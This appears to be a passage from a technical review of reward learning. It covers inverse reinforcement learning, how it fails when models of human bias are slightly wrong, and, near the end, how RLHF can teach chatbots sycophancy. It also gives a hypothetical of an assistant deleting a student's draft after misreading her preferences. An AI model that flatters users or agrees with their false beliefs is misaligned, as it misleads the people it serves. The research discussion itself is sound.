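If the motorway is better by 0.001, a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 takes it at the fork on 50.025 per cent of mornings. If the lane is better by 0.001, she takes the motorway on 49.975 per cent. Reversing her preference therefore changes her choice on only one morning in 2,000. Any bias that shifts her behaviour by that much can make the learner infer the opposite of what she wants.

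A natural objection is that nobody has preferences this weak. Skalse and Abate showed that setting a minimum size for reward functions does not rule them out. The motorway could be worth 100.001 and the lane 100, or the other way round. Both reward functions are large, but nearly all of that size comes from the 100 that both roads share, which doesn't affect her choice.

A minimum size for the part of the reward that influences choices would work better. If the commuter's gap is at least 0.5 in either direction, she takes her preferred road on at least 62 per cent of mornings, and a shift of one morning in 2,000 cannot change which road she takes more often. Real people also have more than one preference. If she is nearly indifferent between the roads but cares a lot about restaurants, an error about the roads hardly affects her overall ranking, so the STARC distance stays small. The worst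 errors require a person who is nearly indifferent about everything, and a researcher could see in the data that such a person acts almost at random everywhere. This theorem is the least worrying result in the 2024 paper.

### A detour and a discount factor

Errors in the discount factor are more troubling because they may not be detectable from behaviour. Skalse and Abate use an environment with three states to explain the problem. Suppose the states are home, a shop and the office, and a person can go from home straight to the office or pass through the shop on the way.

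Potential shaping changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state the person leaves, s′ is the state they enter, and Φ gives each state any number we like. Let Φ be 1,000 for the shop and 0 for home and the office. With γ = 0.90, this adds 900 to the reward for driving to the shop and takes 1,000 from the reward for driving on to the office. The second amount arrives one step later, so it counts for 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, and the two cancel.

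Imagine two customers for whom driving straight to work is worth 0. The cash customer gets a pleasure worth 1 from the trip to the shop, and the rest of the drive is worth 0. The credit customer gets a pleasure worth 901 but has an unpleasant experience worth −1,000 on the way to the office.

| Customer | Home to shop | Shop to office | Value of detour at γ = 0.90 | Value of detour at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
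| Cash | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

If both customers act with a discount factor of 0.90, each takes the detour on 73 per cent of mornings under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the factor that reflects their real interests is 0.91, both are slightly too impatient. A learner that overlooks this impatience assumes that they act with 0.91, and infers that the detour is better by 1 for each of them. This is correct for the cash customer, but the credit customer would be better off by 9 driving straight to work. A machine acting on the reward inferred for the credit customer would still take the detour every day.

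The detour's value changes by the error in the discount factor multiplied by the amount shifted, here 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An error of 0.001 would have the same effect if the shift were 10,000. Since the shift can be arbitrarily large, an error can reverse the ranking however small it is.

Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping does not affect a human model's predictions, then any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC error below 0.5. The theorem applies to all three standard models and, they expect, to any other model with a fixed discount factor. The environment hardly matters, as long as people's actions affect where they go next.

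The figure is 0.5 because two people can behave identically at one discount factor even though their rankings at another are almost opposite (a distance of nearly 1). The learner infers the same thing about both, so it must be at least half that distance from the truth about one of them. The theorem also applies if we judge the result by the discount factor the person really uses. In that case, the learner's wrong assumption makes many reward functions seem equivalent when they are not, and it may return any of them.

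This contradicts their guess from the year before, at least if that guess is read as a guarantee. An error of 0.01 would also be optimistic. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, and that it can be hard to work out which discount factor produced a given policy.

### A slippery floor

A corresponding theorem covers errors in the assumed dynamics. If moving reward between an action's possible outcomes does not change a model's predictions, then any error in the dynamics, even about the result of one action in one state, again rules out a guarantee below 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that this applies to every human model based on Q, the long-run value of each action, because Q depends only on averages over outcomes. A more realistic model of how people choose would have the same problem if it were also based on Q.

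The example is a square grid on which a person can move up, down, left or right. A person who leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite edge. On a dry floor, every move goes as intended. On a slippery floor, each move is equally likely to go straight, diagonally to one side, or diagonally to the other. The rewards below depend only on the direction in which the person actually moves, and they have the property needed for the example.

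| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0. People with these two reward functions therefore behave identically. On the dry floor, they want opposite things, because moving right earns 1 under A and −1 under B.

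The two floors are very different, but the theorem also covers floors that are almost alike. If one move in a hundred slips, reward B must assign 199 to veering right, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. A smaller error in the dynamics requires a more extreme reward, just as a smaller error in the discount factor required a larger shift at the shop. Large stakes on rare events are less odd outside a grid. People buy lottery tickets for an unlikely prize and insurance against an unlikely loss, and a learner with slightly wrong odds could misread either purchase.

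These examples also show what can happen when the human model is perfect but the world changes. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics, or one discount factor, can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one under another. A learner that knew everything about the slippery floor still could not tell reward A from reward B, and the difference would appear only when the floor dried. This weakens one of the main reasons for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour, which was that a machine could then act sensibly in situations the person had never faced.

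More varied data can help, because anyone who watched the same people on both floors would see one of them turn round when the floor dried. But the proof Rawat and Rust cite about learning from two environments assumes a correct model of how the person plans, so it doesn't apply to a learner that has the discount factor slightly wrong in both.

### Worst cases and likely cases

These results are all about guarantees. A single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail the definition of robustness, even if the model would work well for almost everyone. Skalse and Abate point this out and discuss two ways to make the analysis less severe.

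One option is to restrict the reward functions under consideration. For example, if only one step of any journey can carry a reward, reward cannot be shifted to another step, and errors in the discount factor do no harm. Skalse and Abate point out that this case is easy because the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Less drastic restrictions might also exclude the damaging pairs, but they help only if they still allow the person's true reward function.

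The other is to use probabilities. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the true reward function belongs to some set of likely ones, and the learner always picks from that set when something in it fits the behaviour. If the human model is robust within the set, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error will stay below the chosen limit. The set might contain only simple reward functions, or only those with few rewarded steps. Nobody has yet shown that a realistic set of this kind could exclude the reversals and still include what people want.

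The credit customer suggests that this will be difficult, because her reward function is simple and ordinary. It consists of two numbers, where the cash customer's has one. Someone who takes out a mortgage, pays for a degree or puts off an operation weighs a large loss at one time against a large gain at another, and when the two nearly balance, a small error in the discount factor can reverse the conclusion. A researcher could rule out the credit customer by assuming that nobody faces such trade-offs, but the learner would then misread people who do.

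The 9 she loses is everything that the choice of route can affect, so it is a total reversal by the STARC distance, but it is only about 1 per cent of the 901 or the 1,000. When advantages and disadvantages nearly balance, the loss from choosing wrongly is usually small compared with the amounts involved. This is less reassuring when those amounts are enormous, as they might be for a machine that plans on behalf of a whole society.

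Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in the real world may be prohibitively difficult, and that people should use IRL cautiously and examine the results. Their theorems show that small errors in common assumptions can reverse a ranking, but not how often this would happen with people's real preferences. The theorems also don't cover hyperbolic discounting, which would explain Alice's procrastination and which Skalse and Abate list as an open question.

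### How both sets of theorems can be true

Hong and colleagues proved that reward error grows at most in proportion to modelling error, while Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small modelling error can reverse a ranking. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Hong and colleagues' linear bound | Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorems |
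|---|---|---|
| Reward functions allowed | Those for which the human model is strongly log-concave | All of them, or all of a given size for small changes in behaviour |
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference between the numbers | STARC distance, which compares rankings |
| Size of the modelling error | KL divergence at the person's true reward | Change in behaviour, discount factor or dynamics |
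| Worst case or average | Average over situations, for one true reward | Worst case over all allowed rewards |
| Is the best-fitting reward unique? | Assumed to be | No |

Uniqueness is the sharpest conflict. At the shop, a Boltzmann driver's behaviour depends only on

(home to shop) + γ × (shop to office) − (direct road).

Adding γx to the first reward and subtracting x from the second leaves this total unchanged for every x. The likelihood of the recorded journeys is therefore unchanged too, so strong log-concavity fails and the bound is infinite, even if the human model is correct. The same happens in every environment where potential shaping is possible, so the linear bound cannot apply to a learner that considers all reward functions. Hong and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem because their learner had only one number to infer, so it could not offset a change in one step's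 reward with a change in another's.

A small modelling error can still reverse the result when the learner can infer a unique reward. Suppose the learner knows that the credit customer's drive from the shop to the office is worth −1,000 and that the direct road is worth 0, and has to infer only the reward for reaching the shop. It assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and sees her take the detour on 73 per cent of mornings, so it infers 911 when the truth is 901. This error of 10 is proportional to the error in the discount factor, as in Hong and colleagues' corollary about short-sighted people. But the true value of the detour is −9, so the error makes the detour look worthwhile. When rewards are large, a small error in the discount factor can therefore reverse the result even though the error in the inferred reward is only proportional to it.

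The two groups also disagree about which modelling errors are small. If the learner's model had the credit customer's true reward and assumed a discount factor of 0.91, it would predict that she takes the detour about once in 8,000 mornings, but she takes it on 73 per cent of them. The KL divergence is 6.0, more than 20 times the figure for the commuter with the habit, so by Hong and colleagues' measure the modelling error is very large and their theorem allows a large reward error. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the modelling error is 0.01. Neither measure is wrong, but a researcher is more likely to know that an assumed discount factor is accurate to within 0.01 than to know the KL divergence at the true reward.

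Limits on the rewards bring the results closer together. If no single reward at the shop can exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Something similar holds for the Boltzmann model in any finite task, provided we cap the size of the whole reward function and set a minimum size for the part that affects the ranking. The STARC error then shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does. Otherwise, there would be smaller and smaller discount errors that all left a reward error above some fixed size. In the limit, a learner with exactly the right discount factor would confuse two reward functions with different rankings, which Skalse and Abate prove cannot happen. The same reasoning works for errors in the dynamics and for small changes in behaviour. It does not show how small the error has to be, which depends on how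 large the cap is compared with the minimum.

Two results from 2026 also narrow the gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's curvature-weighted distance ignores differences between reward functions that are due only to potential shaping. The guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers the reward a machine loses, and is useful when people act close to optimally by their own values.

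The credit customer falls far short of this. She takes the detour on 73 per cent of mornings, so she already loses 6.6 on an average day, and the machine increases this to 9. In a single choice between two options, a machine that always takes the option the person takes more often can lose at most twice as much as the person does, because it picks the worse option only if the person already does so at least half the time.

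No such limit applies once the situation changes. Suppose the learner infers that she is a cash customer, which her behaviour can never contradict, and the machine then has to drive her from the shop to the office. It can take the usual road or a toll road that costs her 5. It estimates that the usual road costs her nothing, so it takes that road, and she loses 1,000.

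## Building better human models

The learner that misread the credit customer had her discount factor wrong by 0.01. An obvious reply is that researchers should measure discount factors, and everything else about people, more carefully. That would answer the objection only if more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

Some researchers write known biases into the model by hand. Others have the learner estimate the biases from data. Still others train large neural networks to predict behaviour without specifying any biases.

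### Writing known biases in

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2015 program allows for two kinds of human mistake, false beliefs and impatience. It represents a person by what they value, what they believe, how noisy their choices are, how impatient they are, and whether they foresee their own temptations. For each combination in a grid of possibilities, it calculates how probable the person's actions would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable the combination is given those actions.

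This model of hyperbolic impatience divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1 and a woman sets out for a vegetarian café six steps away, which is worth 15 to her. Her route passes a doughnut shop after four steps, and doughnuts are worth 10. At the start, the café feels worth 15/7, or about 2.14, and the doughnuts 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts feel worth 10 and the café, now two steps away, only 15/3 = 5, so she buys doughnuts. Someone who foresaw this would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

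In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. A learner that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. The program, which accounts for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of error of seven points, the judges' figure is hard to distinguish from an even split.

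In another test, 71 people who weren't sure what the walker knew wrote their own explanations of a single trip. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations in a similar order. Even with a good list of biases, observing only a few actions may therefore leave several possible accounts of what someone wants.

Researchers continue to add biases in this way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds biases in what people pay attention to. But somebody has to think of each bias first, and the learner will misread people who have a bias that nobody included.

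### What a short-sighted person gives away

*Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, uses simulated people to test how much each bias matters. It starts from the calculation that a rational planner repeats for each state. The planner takes the best available action and adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. Replacing "best" with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann-rational person, inflating the chances of good outcomes gives an optimist, and stopping the calculation after a few steps gives someone short-sighted. For each kind of person, the paper measures how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to their true reward function.

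In 20 small random tasks, every kind of bias tested except one modelled on prospect theory made inference easier at some strength, for a learner that knew exactly which bias a person had. The researchers had expected biases to make inference harder even for such a learner. Given 30 recorded steps, the learner did best when the person was a fairly strong optimist.

An example on a small frozen lake shows why. The lake is a five-by-five grid with a hole worth −10 and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4 each. A step goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the far reward square is worth 4 to someone, and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person walks around the hole to the far square in both cases. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the near square if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. If the learner starts out thinking the two cases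 are equally likely, it stays at 50 per cent after watching the rational person, but becomes almost certain which case is true after watching the short-sighted one.

Noise has the same effect in the example of the commuter at the fork. If she never makes mistakes, she takes the motorway every morning whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. If she occasionally takes the worse road, the frequency of her mistakes shows the size of her preference. Chan and colleagues prove that, in extreme cases, a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour can fully reveal the reward even though a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about it.

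They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. The log loss below is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. Lower is better, and it starts at 1.386, before the learner has seen anything. The last column, which comes from a different inference method, shows the reward a car earns by acting on the estimate, as a share of the best possible reward.

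| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss after watching | Reward from acting on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward function, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that function. Drivers with a shorter planning horizon went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. They drove worse, but their behaviour revealed more about what they wanted.

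All this assumes the learner knows that the person plans only a few steps ahead. On the frozen lake, a learner with the Boltzmann model sees the person walk to the near square and concludes it is worth nearly as much as the far one. But if the person looks at most four steps ahead, they never considered the far square, which could be worth four times as much. Across the experiments, using the Boltzmann model for a systematically biased person did far more harm than the bias itself. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

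But approximate knowledge of the bias was often good enough. When the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it usually still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it confused a steep discount with a fixed planning horizon, which are both forms of short-sightedness. This is some of the best evidence for graceful degradation, at least among models with the right general form. However, the researchers chose both the biases and the models, and the learner only had to choose from a short list of reward functions (25 on the lake) that always included the true one.

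### Learning the bias from data

If nobody can list every bias, the learner might discover them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) introduces this idea with a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic, but a learner that knows only about impatience might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

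One method replaces the fixed human model with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's behaviour. The learner can then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function instead.

Since behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from their values, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They admit that this is strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. They then tried two further assumptions:

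- *Some rewards are known.* The network learns how the person plans from tasks with known rewards, and the learner uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal planners. The learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together, so the search starts near rationality.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated person on maps of 14 by 14 squares. Six kinds were rational, overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, or impatient in one of two ways, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each learner had 8,000 demonstrations. The table gives the reward from acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, and the percentage of actions predicted correctly after the walls on the map were moved.

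| Learner | Reward, average over all 12 | Reward, rational person | Actions predicted, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network that starts near optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
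| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

Learning the bias gained seven to ten points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But when people were biased and not noisy, the exact planner in the last row recovered more reward than either learning method, even though it ignored the bias. The networks lost more reward by planning approximately than they gained by being flexible. The exact planner failed badly with some of the noisy people, however, recovering only 9 per cent with the noisy version of the rational person. Flexibility therefore protected against severe failures more than it improved results in general.

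The network with no starting assumption predicted the rational person's actions best but recovered almost none of the reward, so choosing between these learners by predictive accuracy would have selected the one that was worst at recovering the reward. Without a bias towards rationality, the network could not distinguish a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative.

Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make the approach practical. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so approximate planning is presumably more practical now, but the approach still needs a starting assumption.

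The recent pedestrian study by Kim and colleagues builds on this work and uses real people. Their learner contains several policies, which look 2, 3, 5 or 10 moves ahead and share one reward function. A separate network, the router, sets each policy's weight in each situation. The learner first infers the reward with all the policies weighted equally, then trains the router. Learning the reward and the router together predicted people's actions less well.

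The router helped the method predict more of people's moves, but it could not affect the reward, which may partly explain why the inferred reward stayed so close to the standard method's. The planning depths do seem to reflect differences between participants, because measures based on them correlated with self-reported anxiety in the crossing task and with impulsivity in the driving game.

### False beliefs about how things work

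People also make mistakes because they misjudge what their actions will do, as when a driver skids on an icy road. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats such a person as acting sensibly given their beliefs about the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. If the learner can work out those beliefs, the person's actions become good evidence of what they want. Skalse and Abate showed that if the learner overlooks even a small error in those beliefs, it is not guaranteed to infer what the person wants.

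The learner first watches people perform tasks with known rewards and searches for the dynamics under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. To do this, it fits action values that make the recorded choices likely under the maximum causal entropy model, and penalises values that don't follow from the known rewards and the candidate dynamics. It then treats the dynamics it finds as people's beliefs about how the world works, and uses them to infer rewards in new tasks.

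One known task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs. If someone is walking towards a flag, the learner could explain any step by supposing they think every step leads straight to the flag. With several tasks, each with a different flag, a single set of beliefs has to explain all the routes, which rules out this explanation.

In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, while the two-stage method recovered them accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

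Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the model that best fit their actions assumed they expected a slower game. Software used this model to infer from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, then fired the thrusters to take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

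It is less clear that the software had found the players' beliefs. Slow reactions could also make people play as if they expected a slower game. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would have made the game easier in either case. The experiment with people tested only the help, not whether the method could recover a reward function. The description of beliefs in the game had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than it would take to describe what someone believes about a city or an economy.

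### Predicting behaviour at scale

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices.

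Centaur gave an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64 per cent to the responses of participants left out of its training data. Specialised models from psychology averaged 57 per cent, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour well in new tasks. In a game with three options, unlike any in its training data, it averaged 66 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a specialised model fitted to a similar two-option game.

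Many psychologists doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that it recalls more digits and responds faster than people can. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it.

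These critics are concerned with psychology, but one test matters directly for reward learning. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When the researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. Its predictions were worse than with the original text, so it made some use of the context. But it could apparently predict choices fairly well from patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

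Such patterns are good evidence for forecasting but a problem for inferring rewards, which requires a human model to predict how behaviour would change if the person wanted something else. Centaur has no separate input for what a person wants. A researcher could try to get around this by changing the goal or the payoffs in the description of an experiment, then comparing the predicted choices with a person's real ones. This would work only if the predictions changed with the stated goal in the way people's choices do, and the test with misleading instructions gives reason to doubt that.

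Centaur may be more useful for improving other models. Its developers studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings. A language model suggested that people count the favourable ratings and use the best expert to break ties. On a standard score where lower is better, this rule got 181.7 and Centaur got 72.5. The developers examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that in all of them people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that blends the two strategies scored 71.7 and is simple enough to read.

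Researchers can therefore use a highly accurate predictor to show that a readable model has missed a pattern in people's behaviour and to help find that pattern, but they can't use it to tell whether the pattern reflects a mistake or a preference. For example, someone who follows the best expert may be reasoning badly about the evidence or may care more about that expert's opinion.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes several successors to Centaur, including models trained on large social surveys and social media, and GeCCo, which has a language model write readable models of behaviour as computer code. GeCCo's models matched or beat Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish (2026) let AI agents design experiments, run them on Centaur instead of people, and rewrite whichever theory did worse. Some of the resulting theories also held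 up when tested against human choices in ten further experiments. Critics still question what such accuracy means, for example in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026). No published work seems to have tested Centaur or its successors as the human model in reward learning.

### When a better predictor infers worse

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate human models generally led to more accurate rewards. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that a more realistic model can also be riskier to use. It compares people who simply pursue a goal with people who are trying to teach it.

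Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is allowed, then sees a person on the pavement. A *literal* robot, which assumes that the person is just walking, lowers the probability to one third. A *pedagogic* robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. If a literal robot observes a teacher, it only learns less than it could have.

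Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot share a goal, a literal robot working with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot working with a non-teacher. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher adapts to it. With a non-teacher, it does at least as well as a pedagogic robot would, because it has the right model of that person.

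They checked this on data from 60 people who moved across coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who were not teaching. Contrary to the prediction, with people who were teaching it was no better than the literal robot at working out which tiles were safe, even though its model predicted their moves better.

Part of the reason is that only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better. In simulations, this lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten points, which was not enough to explain the result. Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a blend of the two models. The blend predicted the teachers far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's inferences.

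Bayes' rule explains how this can happen:

log P(behaviour | want) = log P(want | behaviour) + log P(behaviour) − log P(want).

The left side is the predictive score of a human model, averaged over people whose wants are known. The first term on the right measures how well the learner infers those wants, and the last depends only on the learner's initial assumptions. The middle term measures how well the learner predicts behaviour without information about what anyone wants. An increase in the middle term can therefore raise a model's predictive score even if its inferences about people's wants stay the same or get worse.

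Milli and Dragan give a small example, adapted here to commuters. On three of nine mornings, the commuters want speed, and they take the motorway twice and the high street once. On the other six, they want scenery, and they take the high street twice and the lane four times. The learner assumes that the two wants are equally common. It has two candidate models, which differ only in their predictions for commuters who want scenery.

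| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery: chance of the high street | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Scenery: chance of the lane | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the nine choices, given the wants | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of the nine wants, given the choices | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the real frequencies exactly and predicts the choices four times better, but it is worse at inferring what people want. (The published proof has an error in an exponent that would make the last figure 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the example's own data give 0.148.) The difference in inference comes entirely from the high street, where Model 1 leaves the learner undecided, while Model 2 makes scenery the more likely want, which is right two times out of three.

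The learner's other assumption is also wrong, because wanting scenery is twice as common as wanting speed in these data. With that assumption corrected, Model 1 would also score 0.148. Model 2's error about the lane happened to cancel the error about how common each want is, so correcting only the lane error made the inference worse. Researchers who improve a human model one piece at a time can run into this problem at any stage. The result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem, which limits how large the reward error can be but does not imply that each more accurate model will do better than the last.

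A researcher could instead choose the model that infers people's wants best. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because every adjustment involves a sum over all possible reward functions. It also requires data from people whose wants are already known, which Shah and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues also needed.

### People who are still learning

Even an accurate model can go out of date, because people change as they gain experience. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they love thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them.

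An observer who assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero can guess that the person's favourite option in each situation is the one they last chose there. If each step is worth at most 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the loss from the person's own mistakes, or at most 1 more per situation if there are several situations. This is close to copying the person with a short delay. It does not show what to suggest to the film viewer when there are no thrillers left.

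Suppose instead that the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Early mistakes then become a smaller and smaller share of the record, so the observer can treat the frequencies of all past choices as if they came from an experienced person. If the commuter chose at random for her first 100 mornings and then took the motorway 73 per cent of the time, the observer would infer a reward gap of 0.89 after 1,000 mornings and 0.99 after 10,000, compared with a true gap of 1.0.

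Both methods rely on people eventually correcting their own mistakes. The commuter with the habit never corrects hers, so neither guarantee applies to her, however long she drives.

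## Learning from people's judgements instead of their actions

The commuter's habit misleads a learner because it affects her while she is driving. If somebody showed her both roads on a map and asked which was better, she might well choose the motorway. RLHF relies on judgements of this kind, because people compare outputs that a language model has already produced.

Asking people for judgements removes one source of error, because the learner no longer needs to know how they plan. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal case, in which raters see everything that happened and choose between whole courses of events by the Boltzmann formula. Enough of these comparisons reveal the total reward of each course, up to a constant that affects no decision. If the credit customer compared whole journeys with a clear head, her answers would show that the detour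 leaves her worse off, and nobody would have to measure her discount factor.

The learner still needs a model of how people judge, so premise 1 of the objection applies here too. The standard model assumes that raters see everything that matters, hold true beliefs about it, and err only at random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers also usually give every comparison the same β. Using a single β treats people as equally reliable about everything.

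### A liking for agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a rater compares a reply that corrects the user with one that agrees. On reflection, the rater values the correction 1.0 more than the agreement, but agreement is pleasant to read, which adds 1.5 to its pull. The rater chooses the correction 38 per cent of the time, and the learner infers that agreeing is better by 0.5. The numbers are the same as in the example of the commuter's habit, and again more data of the same kind would not correct the error. The result is *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy.

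Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens across many possible replies. For every pair of an agreeing and a correcting reply, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, and average these over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the formula that the learner assumes, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. For example, if agreeing replies win 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

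Training then makes replies with higher rewards more likely. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(strength × reward), where strength is how heavily training weights the reward. If the original model agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 0.5 raises that to 41 per cent at a strength of 1, and to 76 per cent at a strength of 4.

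To find out how often real reward functions have this fault, Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger pool made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

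They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5, and the model would still agree 30 per cent of the time. A reward that matched the rater's considered view would have cut this to 14 per cent at a strength of 1, so the penalty keeps the error from growing but does not recover what the rater values. The method also needs software that can tell when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them.

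### How much raters like it

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that human ratings were partly responsible for sycophancy. They used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

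More recent measurements suggest that raters' preference for agreeable replies is weak overall and depends on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three collections of human comparisons. The more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and the reply should have agreed. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal conflicts, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection that samples raters in five countries to study differences in values.

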